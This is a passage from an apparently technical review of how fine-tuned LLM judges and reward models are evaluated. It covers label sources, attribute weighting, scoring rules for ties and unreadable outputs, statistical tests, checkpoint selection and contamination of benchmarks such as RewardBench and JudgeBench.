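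The results also offer some support for imitation. JudgeLM-33B agreed with people 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. It also gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places 91.4% of the time, against GPT-4's 85.8%. Training on many judgments may have averaged out some of GPT-4's random mistakes. Only the test with human labels could show such an improvement, because a test that uses GPT-4's labels counts every disagreement with GPT-4 as an error.

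Some builders of model-labelled benchmarks have tried to show that their labels don't depend on one model. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which presents LegalRewardBench, had other LLM judges repeat the labelling. The new labels kept the same preferred answer in 91.7% of pairs and reversed the preference in 1.2%. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, a second labeller from a different model family matched 96.5% of the 1,065 test labels. The fine-tuned model scored 86.9%, and 89% of its errors were on items where the two labellers agreed, so random mistakes by the original labeller can explain few of those errors.

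*DeepResearch RewardBench* argues in its defence that the models it tested had almost no overlap with those that produced the labels, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. Of the 19 models tested, only GPT-4.1 took part in the labelling.

Using a different model protects less than it seems to, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. In the cases where Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human label, the LLM judges gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, while independent errors would have produced about 50% agreement. On all seven sets that used graded ratings, the judges also agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

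The disagreement could be partly due to the human labels. Most of the judges gave lower ratings than people did, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. Either way, checking one model's labels with another model can catch random errors but may miss errors or standards that the models share.

### Separating the comparison from the priorities

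Two judges can disagree because they assess an answer's qualities differently or because they weight those qualities differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets, including RewardBench, JudgeBench and PPE, and had 21 LLM judges pick the better answer in each pair. The judges ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

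Each judge also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and length, taking one attribute at a time and seeing the answers in both orders. This took 182.7 million model calls in total. Two small judges mostly chose whichever answer came second, so Cao and colleagues left them out of the main agreement analysis.

When two of the remaining 19 judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that counted. For one pair of answers about home workouts, eight judges preferred answer A and eleven preferred B. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insightfulness found A more insightful.

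The 85.9% covers only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders, about 22% of the total. When Cao and colleagues used a single order, agreement fell to 69.5%. Agreement was also lower on some of the most important attributes. Across all 21 judges, those that chose different winners agreed 66.0% of the time on which final answer was more correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy, but 91.5% on harmfulness. The judges therefore agree on more than their verdicts suggest, but they often differ about facts.

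Seven people showed a similar pattern on 23 pairs, agreeing on 62.1% of overall preferences and 92.3% of attribute comparisons. Cao and colleagues picked 21 of these pairs because the models disagreed about them, so the 62.1% figure does not estimate how often people agree in general.

To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues used a logistic formula like the one behind scalar reward models:

$$P(\text{A wins}) \approx \sigma(b + w_1d_1 + w_2d_2 + \dots + w_{87}d_{87})$$

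Each *d* is 1 if the judge finds more of that attribute in answer A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if its verdict is unclear. Each *w* is the attribute's weight, and *b* is a constant. Suppose the judge finds A more detailed and B more concise. If *b* is 0, weights of 0.5 on detail and 0.2 on conciseness make A the likely winner. Swapping the weights makes B the likely winner, even though the judge's verdicts on the two attributes haven't changed.

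Cao and colleagues then kept every attribute comparison fixed and used 75% of the pairs to fit new weights to each dataset's reference labels, leaving the rest for testing. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and each of the 21 judges improved on average. The language models did not change, so a gain of five or six points in judgment accuracy can come entirely from weighting the attributes differently.

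The averages for individual datasets differ widely. In every row below, the weights were fitted to training labels from the same dataset, so poor transfer from another dataset cannot explain a drop.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Benchmark | 65.1% | 94.4% | +29.4 |
| MT-Bench | People | 62.1% | 78.5% | +16.5 |
| Nectar | AI | 64.5% | 75.1% | +10.6 |
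| PPE, checkable answers | Benchmark | 66.6% | 74.5% | +7.8 |
| PPE, human votes | People | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | Benchmark | 84.6% | 86.5% | +1.9 |
| RewardBench | Benchmark | 87.5% | 87.3% | −0.2 |
| JudgeBench | Benchmark | 73.2% | 70.9% | −2.4 |

On RM-Bench, several judges reached 99.7% accuracy, and Mistral-Small-24B rose from 29.7% to 94.1%. Cao and colleagues used only one of the benchmark's nine style combinations, in which the chosen answer is plain and the rejected one is elaborate. The longer answer was correct in 3.8% of these pairs, so the fine-tuned judges could use style to predict the label. A judge that always chose the plainer answer would do equally well on these pairs, but not on the full benchmark. The average gain across the other 16 datasets was 3.99 points.

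On JudgeBench, where labels depend on whether an answer is correct, 12 of the 21 judges became less accurate. Nine of the ten that started above 80% fell, including Kimi-K3, the largest, which dropped from 93.5% to 80.5%. Weaker judges tended to improve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, for example, rose from 50.6% to 66.9%. A strong judge may reach its direct verdict by solving the problem, which a weighted sum of attributes can't reproduce. The fit also used only 463 training pairs for 87 weights, and the test used only 154, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

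Cao and colleagues compared reweighting with ordinary fine-tuning on four of the judges. The figures measure agreement with the labels on the same 11,765 test pairs. The smaller training set has 256 labels from each dataset.

| Judge | Unadapted | Fine-tuned, 256 each | Reweighted, 256 each | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
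| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

Reweighting did better on all four judges when there were few labels, but fine-tuning did better on the three Qwen judges with all 35,156 training labels. Cao and colleagues ran each fine-tuning condition only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Full fine-tuning may have done better because it improved the judges' assessments, or because it taught them to weigh attributes differently for different prompts. The researchers did not repeat the attribute comparisons after fine-tuning, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

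Giving the judges the six most heavily weighted attributes as written criteria raised agreement for all four, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Reweighting the same six attributes raised it more for three judges and by nearly the same amount for the fourth.

### When matching a standard is the goal

A gain that comes from new priorities can still be useful. Many judging tasks have no single correct answer, and a developer may want a judge that follows a particular standard. A company that wants short replies from its support chatbot needs a judge that prefers short replies. If fine-tuning raises agreement from 66% to 72% on labels that reflect this preference, the judge is more useful to the company even if it is no better at detecting false statements. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's higher Safety score on RewardBench 2 also matters to a developer who wants a judge that follows the refusal policy behind the Safety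 labels.

However, the labels must follow the standard the developer wants, and standards differ between datasets. Choosing the more verbose answer matches 79% of the labels in Nectar but 27% in PPE's checkable set. A judge that learned from Nectar to favour verbose answers could lose accuracy on PPE without any change in its ability to compare answers. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend that people who train or test judges state which attributes should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them.

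## How much of a gain can scoring choices and chance explain?

A judge's score can change even if its verdicts and the reference labels stay the same, because it also depends on the benchmark's scoring rules. These rules set how much each domain counts, how much credit a tie gets and how to score an output that a program can't read. If a paper scores the base model and the fine-tuned model under different rules, the reported gain includes the effect of that difference. Even under the same rules, fine-tuning can affect the score without improving the model's judgment, by changing how often it declares a tie or writes in the wrong format. On a test of 350 pairs, the error due to chance can also be as large as the gain.

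### Averaging over domains or prompts

The overall score on RewardBench 2 is an unweighted average of its six domains. Weighting Malik and colleagues' domain scores by the number of prompts instead gives different results:

| Model | Average over domains | Average over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 80.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 84.4% |

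Gemini leads the smaller Skywork model in the last row by 1.1 points on one average and trails it by 4.0 on the other. The Skywork model does well on Focus and Safety, which contain half of the prompts. Gemini's advantage is in Math, which has only 183 prompts. Both averages are valid, but a paper that uses one for its baseline and the other for its result could report a gain of several points when the model hasn't improved.

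Under the unweighted average, each of the 160 prompts in precise instruction following is worth 0.10 points of the overall score. If a fine-tuned model judges ten more of them correctly, the overall score rises by one point.

A good average can also hide poor accuracy in one domain. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested one judge on 485 pairs from RewardBench 2 with a strict prompt. The judge met their standard overall but chose the labelled answer in only 58 of the 154 pairs (38%) on precise instruction following. They counted ties as misses, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the judge preferred the wrong answers.

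### Ties and unreadable outputs

Suppose a base model judges 100 pairs. It gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and calls the other 10 ties. Fine-tuning teaches it to always name a winner, so it guesses on those 10 pairs and gets 5 right. Its verdicts on the other 90 stay the same.

| Scoring rule | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties count as errors | 70.0% | 75.0% | +5.0 |
| Ties earn half a point | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.0 |
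| Ties are left out | 77.8% | 75.0% | −2.8 |

Of the three rules, only half credit ensures that guessing makes no difference on average. Malik and colleagues' partial credit for tied ratings works the same way.

A single paper can treat ties in different ways. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a test called PointRubric, in which GPT-4o checks each answer against six criteria and gives it a weighted total score. To compare judges on pairs of answers, they left out pairs that GPT-4o had tied and gave half credit for 287 ties by their own judge. For another measure, they counted a tie as correct if GPT-4o's scores were also tied. The 521 held-out questions have four answers each, which makes at most 3,126 pairs, so counting the 287 ties as errors would have lowered their judge's 92.4% accuracy by at least 4.6 points.

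Unreadable outputs can matter even more. Xie and colleagues compared their judge with Rubric-RM, an existing family of models that read a rubric and two answers and name the better one. A program often couldn't find a verdict in their outputs. The second test in the table, RaR-Science-Static, uses science questions.

| Test and model | Readable outputs | Accuracy, unreadable counted as wrong | Accuracy on readable outputs |
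|---|---|---|---|
| PointRubric, Rubric-RM-4B | 62.7% | 32.2% | 51.3% |
| PointRubric, Rubric-RM-8B | 39.6% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| RaR-Science-Static, Rubric-RM-4B | 72.7% | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| RaR-Science-Static, Rubric-RM-8B | 40.1% | 21.0% | 52.3% |

If unreadable outputs count as wrong, accuracy is the share of outputs that are readable multiplied by the accuracy on those outputs. On PointRubric, the smaller model scores highest under this rule, at 32.2%, but the larger model scores highest, at 57.5%, when unreadable outputs are excluded. Tossing a coin for each unreadable output would give the smaller model about 51% and the larger one about 53%.

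The 32.2% figure looks worse than guessing mostly because of formatting. Xie and colleagues had also adapted Rubric-RM to a task it wasn't built for, so the failure rates may be a poor guide to how it performs in normal use.

Fine-tuning usually shows a judge many verdicts in the required format, so it can quickly fix the problem of unreadable outputs. If unreadable outputs count as wrong, raising the share of readable outputs from 80% to 100% raises the score from 60% to 75%, even if accuracy on readable outputs stays at 75%. That gain is useful to someone who needs automatic verdicts, although a clearer instruction or a better parser might have fixed the problem without training.

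Leaving out unreadable outputs can also distort the comparison. If a judge fails to produce a verdict mainly on difficult pairs, its score covers an easier test than its rival's. Reporting the share of readable outputs next to both scores lets readers see how much the comparison depends on how unreadable outputs are counted. Usami and colleagues were stricter and did not evaluate any judge with more than 1% invalid outputs. This excluded gpt-oss-20b from one of their studies, although it had picked the labelled answer 98.0% of the time with a neutral prompt.

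### Answer order and the number of wrong answers

A judge might identify the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs and pick whichever answer comes first in the other 30. If the order is random, it gets about 15 of those 30 right and scores about 85%. If it gets credit only for picking the better answer in both orders, it fails on all 30 and scores 70%. If the benchmark always puts the better answer first, it scores 100%.

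Now suppose fine-tuning removes the judge's preference for the first answer but teaches it nothing about quality. On the 30 difficult pairs, it now picks an arbitrary favourite and keeps it in both orders. It is right on about 15 of them, so it scores 85% under either rule. The paper would report a gain of 15 points if it required agreement in both orders and no gain if it used random order. The 15-point gain would reflect greater consistency, which has some value, but no improvement in recognising better answers. If the judge instead chose at random each time, it would be right in both orders on about a quarter of the 30 pairs and score 77.5% under the rule that requires agreement.

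To separate position bias from preference for a particular answer, Usami and colleagues showed judges 60 pairs of answers in both orders. The answers in each pair were worded differently but met the same checklist. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner every time and Qwen2.5-14B did so 99% of the time. But Llama picked the same position both times in 58 pairs and the same answer in only two, while Qwen picked the same position in 32 pairs and the same answer in 27. Training that only corrected for position would therefore leave Qwen with many preferences that the checklist doesn't explain.

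The number of wrong answers per item also affects the score. Suppose a judge scores the correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time. To get a one-of-four item right, it must do so for all three wrong answers. If the three comparisons are independent, its accuracy is 0.9³, or about 73%. They may not be, since the same confusing prompt could cause all three errors. Accuracy would be 90% if the failures always coincided and 70% if they never did.

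The same arithmetic magnifies gains. Raising the success rate against each wrong answer from 90% to 95% raises one-of-four accuracy from 73% to 86%, so a five-point improvement appears as a 13-point gain. Similarly, a model that scores 94% on pairs would score about 83% on one-of-four items of the same difficulty, so the format may account for part of the 20-point fall in scores from RewardBench to RewardBench 2.

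### Votes and prompts

A generative judge can give different verdicts on the same pair if its outputs are randomly sampled. Some developers therefore take several verdicts and use the majority. Suppose each verdict from a base model has an 80% chance of being right on four-fifths of the pairs and a 30% chance on the rest. One verdict per pair gives 70% accuracy, and the majority of five gives 78.6%, because voting raises accuracy on the first group by more than enough to offset the drop on the second. If a comparison uses five votes from the fine-tuned model but only one from the base model, the apparent gain from training includes 8.6 points that any user could have got by running the base model five times.

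Prompts can have a larger effect. Usami and colleagues gave two judges the same 102 pairs from RewardBench 2 with a neutral prompt and a strict one. Qwen2.5-32B chose the labelled answer 82.4% of the time with the neutral prompt and 58.8% with the strict one. For Qwen3.6-35B, the rates were 87.3% and 79.4%. Ties counted as misses, and a strict prompt had made Qwen2.5-32B declare more ties in an earlier test. Qwen2.5-32B may therefore have become more reluctant to name a winner without becoming worse at comparing answers.

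Malik and colleagues tested each generative judge with both the best-of-four prompt and the rating prompt and reported the better result, reasoning that the best way to prompt a judge was still unsettled. Choosing the higher of two scores also tends to inflate the result by chance. If both prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the higher score exceeds the true accuracy by 0.56 standard errors on average. On the full RewardBench 2 this is about 0.6 points, so real differences between prompts matter more.

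Using the same prompt for both models can be unfair to the base model, because the fine-tuned model was often trained with that exact prompt. Testing the base model with its own best prompt, chosen on separate items, shows whether fine-tuning improved accuracy more than a better prompt would have.

### Standard errors and paired tests

Even with every rule fixed, a different sample of test items would have given a different score. For accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, the usual estimate of this variation is the standard error:

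$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In a hypothetical example, fine-tuning raises accuracy from 80.0% to 82.9% on 350 pairs, the size of JudgeBench. The standard errors of the two scores are 2.1 and 2.0 points, so their 95% intervals, roughly two standard errors on either side, are 76% to 84% and 79% to 87%.

The intervals overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the gain is real. Both models judged the same pairs, so an unusually easy sample would have raised both scores. A paired test removes this shared luck by using only the pairs on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the fine-tuned model corrected *b* errors and made *c* new ones,

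$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A *z* above about 2 in either direction would be unusual if the models were equally accurate. Here are four ways to get the same net gain of ten pairs:

| Errors corrected | New errors | z | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.2 | about 0.1% |
| 15 | 5 | 2.2 | about 3% |
| 30 | 20 | 1.4 | about 16% |
| 40 | 30 | 1.2 | about 23% |

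The strength of the claim therefore depends on numbers that the two percentages don't contain. With 30 corrected errors and 20 new ones, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 7 points. If the models continued to differ in the same proportions, *z* would reach 1.96 at about 670 pairs. An 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size would require about 1,400 pairs.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to find which methods work on small tests and built them into the software package evalstats. For right-or-wrong results, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for one score, the Bonett–Price interval for a paired difference and the McNemar mid-p test for a single comparison. The probabilities in the table come from the McNemar mid-p test.

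Arawjo's simulations used 15 to 100 items, so they don't directly cover the 350-item example. At that size, though, the recommended methods and the simpler formulas nearly agree. The Bonett–Price interval for the 30-to-20 split is −1.2 to 6.8 points.

Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the test results, allowing the same result to be drawn more than once, and measures how much the score varies between samples. On small tests the intervals were usually too narrow. For paired right-or-wrong results, none of the bootstrap methods produced intervals that contained the true value as often as intended, even at 100 items.

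All these formulas need independent items, and many tests have fewer of those than their size suggests. RM-Bench's nine comparisons on one prompt provide less evidence than comparisons on nine separate prompts. Showing a pair in both orders doesn't make it two independent items. Xie and colleagues compared two ways of extracting verdicts from the same model on 4,518 decisions. One method alone was right in 33.0% of them, and the other alone in 7.8%. But the decisions came from only 300 questions, so Xie and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, each with all its answers and criteria.

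### Small domains and many comparisons

Results for individual domains are less certain than the overall score. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.3% on RewardBench 2's 160 prompts for precise instruction following, with a standard error of 3.7 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 76.1% on the 60 prompts left in the 2026 test, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Its 31-point gain over its score with the plain prompt is too large to be luck, but a five-point gain on so few prompts could easily be luck.

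Much of this uncertainty remains in the overall score because that score is an unweighted average over domains. For the Skywork model, the standard error of the average over domains is about 1.1 points, compared with 0.7 for the average over prompts. Precise instruction following, Math and Ties contain 24% of the prompts but account for about 90% of the variance in the overall score. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats the Ties score as a simple accuracy.

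Testing each domain separately also raises the chance of a false positive. If fine-tuning changed nothing and a researcher ran an independent test at the 5% level in each of six domains, the chance of at least one significant result would be 26%. Arawjo recommends wider intervals or adjusted tests when a study makes many comparisons, and cites a review of over 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

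Leaderboards compare every model with every other, which gives chance more opportunities to produce a false difference. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, replace each model's single rank with a range. They run a paired test on every pair of models and adjust for the number of tests. If 3 of 20 models are significantly better than a given model and 6 are significantly worse, its rank could be anywhere from 4th to 14th. In simulations where some models were equally good, their intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for bootstrap intervals.

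The method separated fifteen models into distinct groups on the high school macroeconomics questions in MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects, but it couldn't separate any of them on the abstract algebra questions. A fine-tuned judge that climbs several places on a leaderboard may likewise have moved within a group of models that can't be separated.

Neuhof and Benjamini also combine a model's rank intervals from several tasks to predict its rank on a new one. This would be useful for judges, since their ranks vary widely between domains. Among the 21 models in RewardBench 2's main results table, the leading Skywork model was first on two domains but tenth on Ties. However, the method works poorly with few tasks. With six domains and a 95% interval for each, it can guarantee at most about 66% coverage unless the predicted interval is trivially wide. It also assumes that the tasks are a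 random sample from a larger population, but RewardBench 2's domains were chosen deliberately.

### When the labels are uncertain too

A standard error doesn't account for errors in the labels. If another model supplied the labels, a larger test only measures agreement with that model more precisely. For this case, evalstats includes a correction called prediction-powered inference, which needs human labels for a random sample of the items.

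Suppose a judge gains six points on 350 pairs labelled by a model. People also label a random sample of those pairs. On that sample, the judge gains six points under the model's labels but two under the human labels. In its simplest form, the correction subtracts the four-point difference from the overall gain, leaving two. The model-labelled pairs still make the estimate more precise. By the formula Arawjo reports, if the squared correlation between the two sets of results is 0.4, having human labels for 50 of the 350 pairs can give as precise an estimate as about 76 human labels alone. The package requires at least 15 human labels.

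Arawjo is mainly concerned with studies that use a judge's scores to compare other systems, often citing the judge's high accuracy as the reason to trust those scores. In simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was greatest when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers would usually consider excellent. For yes-or-no scores, better agreement reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Researchers who use a judge to compare systems therefore still need to correct for its errors, even after its accuracy improves.

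### Training runs and chosen checkpoints

Paired tests compare two particular models, but the claim in a paper is usually that a training method works. A number called the seed controls the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so repeating the training with another seed gives a slightly different model.

Malik and colleagues list two reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data that scored 60.0% and 59.1% on RewardBench 2. Another matching pair scored 72.9% and 71.9%. The paper doesn't say whether only the seed differed, and two pairs are too few for a reliable estimate of the variation between runs. Still, they suggest that a one-point gain from a single training run is weak evidence for a new method. Training several models with each method and reporting all the scores would show whether the gain exceeds that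 variation.

Choosing the best run biases the measured gain upward. Developers often save many checkpoints, copies of the model at different stages of training, and test each one. If ten checkpoints are equally accurate and any two of them differ on 50 of the 350 test pairs, the best will score about 2.2 points above their average by luck, on average. With twenty checkpoints, the expected advantage is about 2.7 points, nearly all of the 2.9 points in the example. Neighbouring checkpoints often give similar verdicts, which makes the effect smaller. The base model has only one checkpoint, so it gets no such advantage.

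Training settings offer even more choices. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and reported the best for each combination of base model and data. For one combination, they show nine results, from three learning rates and one, two or three passes through the data. The scores range from 49.8% to 63.5% and average 57.9%. Most of that range probably reflects real differences between the settings, so reporting the best is reasonable if the goal is to show how well a model trained on that data can score. But trying nine settings for a paper's own method and only one for the baseline gives the paper's method an advantage unrelated to its quality.

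The usual solution is to choose on one set of items and report the score on another. Xie and colleagues did this when they trained a small classifier to read verdicts from a model's internal state at one of 28 layers. They chose layer 16 using development questions, and it scored 0.833 on the test questions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights met and unmet criteria equally. Layer 18 had the highest test score, 0.841, so choosing on the test questions would have raised the reported score by 0.008. The bias was small here because many neighbouring layers worked about equally well and the test was fairly large.

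### What item-level results allow

Readers can check many of these points if researchers publish the result for each test item. Such results are available for Malik and colleagues' benchmark. The release covers 188 subjects, evidently the judges and reward models tested, on 1,824 items, slightly fewer than the paper's 1,865 prompts. About 2% of the entries are ties, marked by fractional scores.

With these data, anyone can count the items on which two models differ and run the paired test. They can also check whether a lead remains when they average over prompts instead of domains, treat ties as errors, or remove items with doubtful labels. If many models with good overall scores miss the same item, that item may be worth rechecking.

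Item-level scores still omit the text that each judge wrote, so a zero may mean a wrong verdict or one that the scoring program failed to read. A single score per item also can't show whether the judge would have given a different verdict with the answers in another order. Researchers reporting fine-tuning gains could settle both questions by publishing both the base and fine-tuned models' raw outputs for every item and every order they tested.

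## Could the training data have given away the test?

Even a statistically significant gain can be poor evidence of better judgment if the training data helped the model with that particular benchmark. The most direct help is contamination, which means that the training data contains test items or close copies of them. A reward model trained on a test pair and its label can reproduce the label without comparing the answers. Training data that contains only the prompt, with different answers, helps much less.

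A developer can also fit a model to a benchmark without copying its test items. Suppose a team trains a reward model on each of ten public datasets, scores all ten models on RewardBench, and builds its final training set from the three datasets that did best. That training set contains no test items, but the team has selected it to match RewardBench's criteria for a good answer.

The training and test data may also share a feature, such as a style or a fixed phrase, that predicts the label without any judgment of quality. This is likely when the same procedure produced both sets. Fine-tuning can then teach the model to rely on that feature, and testing on new items from the same procedure won't reveal the problem.

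A search for copied text can reveal contamination, but it can't detect a cue or show why a developer chose one dataset over another.

### Skywork's overlap with RewardBench

In September 2024 the developer Skywork AI released a set of about 80,000 preference pairs. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe the set and two reward models they trained on it. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, led RewardBench with a score of 93.8%.

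Lambert then compared RewardBench's prompts with Skywork's, using a script he describes in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*. The script counts a test prompt as a match if it shares any sequence of 7 to 13 words with a training prompt. It found matches for 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, or 23%. Of these, 297 were coding prompts and 233 were mathematics prompts, just over half of the benchmark's mathematics section. The 297 coding prompts probably cover only about 50 different problems, because RewardBench presents each problem in six programming languages.

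Most of the matching training prompts came from Magpie Ultra, which supplied about a third of Skywork's pairs. To make a Magpie dataset, developers give a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a question a user might ask. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct wrote the prompts and answers for Magpie Ultra. The reward model ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

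Lambert did not expect contamination in data made this way. He suspects that Meta trained Llama on some of the same prompts, so the model reproduced them when asked to invent a question. Some of the prompts were also in use before RewardBench existed. LLMBar, one of RewardBench's sources, took prompts from Alpaca, a popular training set, so part of the overlap arose because test builders borrowed from training data.

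Skywork removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and released a second version of the dataset. Liu and colleagues counted 445 matching training prompts in the new version, down from 5,402. That drop of 4,957 fits the size they give for the cleaned dataset, 77,000 pairs, down from 81,973. But 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match in the cleaned data.

Datasets other than Skywork's also overlapped with RewardBench. The same script matched 381 RewardBench prompts to Nectar and 800 to Preference 700K, which was used to train several competing reward models.

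### What word matching catches and misses

The script's scores indicate how long the shared text was. A single shared seven-word sequence scores 1. An unbroken match of *n* words, where *n* is at least 13, scores 7(*n* − 9), the number of sequences it contains of the lengths the script counts. The top match Lambert lists scored 2,128, equivalent to 313 shared words in a row. The next two scored 350 and 294, equivalent to 59 and 51 words, and matches this long would not occur by accident.

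Short matches are much weaker evidence. The script's standard word counter ignores punctuation and one-character words by default, so these two different problems share nine counted words: "Write a function that takes a list of integers and returns their sum" and "Write a function that takes a list of integers and returns the largest." In Skywork's first dataset, 5,402 training prompts matched only 673 test prompts, or about eight training prompts per test prompt. Llama may have written some prompts repeatedly, but stock phrasing probably accounts for many of the matches.

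A longer minimum length reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. For its next generation of reward models, the team required 13 shared words (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). People who inspected the flagged samples still found that about 23% were false positives.

A longer minimum also misses more overlap. Neither threshold can flag "Name a color of the rainbow", a question from RewardBench 2, because the prompt has only six words. Zhilin Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that a language model can easily paraphrase a prompt, which breaks up the matching sequences. In multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options or writing "a." instead of "A)" can have the same effect.

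### Scores after cleaning

If the overlap had inflated Skywork's scores, removing it should have lowered them. Liu and colleagues retrained both models on the cleaned data and found that their averages rose slightly:

| RewardBench section | Matched prompts | 8B model, before | 8B model, after | 27B model, before | 27B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37 of 358 | 95.8% | 94.7% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
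| Chat Hard | 41 of 456 | 87.3% | 88.4% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Safety | 65 of 740 | 90.6% | 92.7% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Reasoning | 530 of 1,431 | 96.2% | 96.7% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Average | 673 of 2,985 | 92.5% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 94.3% |

The rises of 0.6 and 0.5 points are too small to show that cleaning helped, since two training runs with the same settings can differ by about a point. But they make it unlikely that the models had benefited much from the overlap, especially as both improved on Reasoning, which had most of the matches. Removing every remaining match gave almost the same results.

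A small benefit could still have gone unnoticed. An extra four points of accuracy on the 673 matched prompts would raise overall accuracy by only about one point. Comparing the old and new models on the matched prompts alone would have been a more sensitive test.

The overlap may have had so little effect because the training pairs shared RewardBench's questions but had answers from Llama and labels from ArmoRM, so a reward model could not learn the benchmark's verdicts from them. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs reflected different preferences from RewardBench's. Consistent with this, a reward model that the Skywork team later trained on Magpie Ultra alone scored only 68.1% on RewardBench, among the lowest results for 39 public datasets, although the team may have removed matching prompts first.

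### Choosing data by its score

After releasing the 2024 models, Liu and colleagues used manual inspection and several language models to cut the dataset to 66,000 pairs, which raised the 27B model's RewardBench score to 96.3%. Adding 20,000 selected pairs that they had earlier discarded raised it to 96.8%. They did not release these models, and wrote that it was unclear whether the scores reflected overfitting or better reward signals for RLHF.

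They had also compared eight training losses by RewardBench score, which ranged from 87.6% to 93.8%. A final score on the same benchmark is therefore no longer an independent test result, as is also the case after choosing the best of many checkpoints.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison of 39 datasets, a dataset of Chatbot Arena votes gave the highest accuracy on PPE's human votes, 69.4%, but averaged only 61.7% over seven benchmarks. The dataset with the best average scored 63.1% on PPE's votes. PPE's votes also come from Chatbot Arena, so the six-point advantage may come from the tastes of the same group of voters or from conversations that appear in both sets. A developer who picked the Chatbot Arena data for its PPE score would get a reward model that is worse by most other measures.

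### Wang's test of Skywork-Reward-V2

In July 2025, Skywork released eight new reward models, most of them trained on 26 million preference pairs. The team also released Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, an experimental version of its best model trained on additional pairs made by reversing the labels on discarded data. This version scored highest among open reward models on all seven benchmarks.

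Wang doubted the results partly because the gains were large on every benchmark, even though scores on some of them hardly correlate. It was also surprising that, with the same 26 million pairs, the model built on Llama 3.1 8B beat the one built on the newer Qwen3 8B by 10.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.6 on JudgeBench. Skywork had not released the training data, so Wang could not search it for test items and looked for an indirect check instead.

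The prompts for JudgeBench's 154 multiple-choice knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Each answer still contained its chosen letter elsewhere, so the correct verdict did not change.

| Reward model | Original items | Edited items | Points lost |
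|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M version | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First generation, Llama 3.1 8B, v0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| First generation, Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The experimental model fell behind the standard version, which it had previously led. Wang concluded that the experimental model was substantially more overfitted to these questions than the other four, but said that the test was imperfect and that contamination was possible but not proven.

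The other models' losses provide a baseline. Skywork released v0.1 before JudgeBench appeared, so training on JudgeBench cannot explain its 5.5-point loss. The repeated letters may simply make an answer's conclusion easier to find. The suspicious part is therefore the experimental model's additional loss of about eight points.

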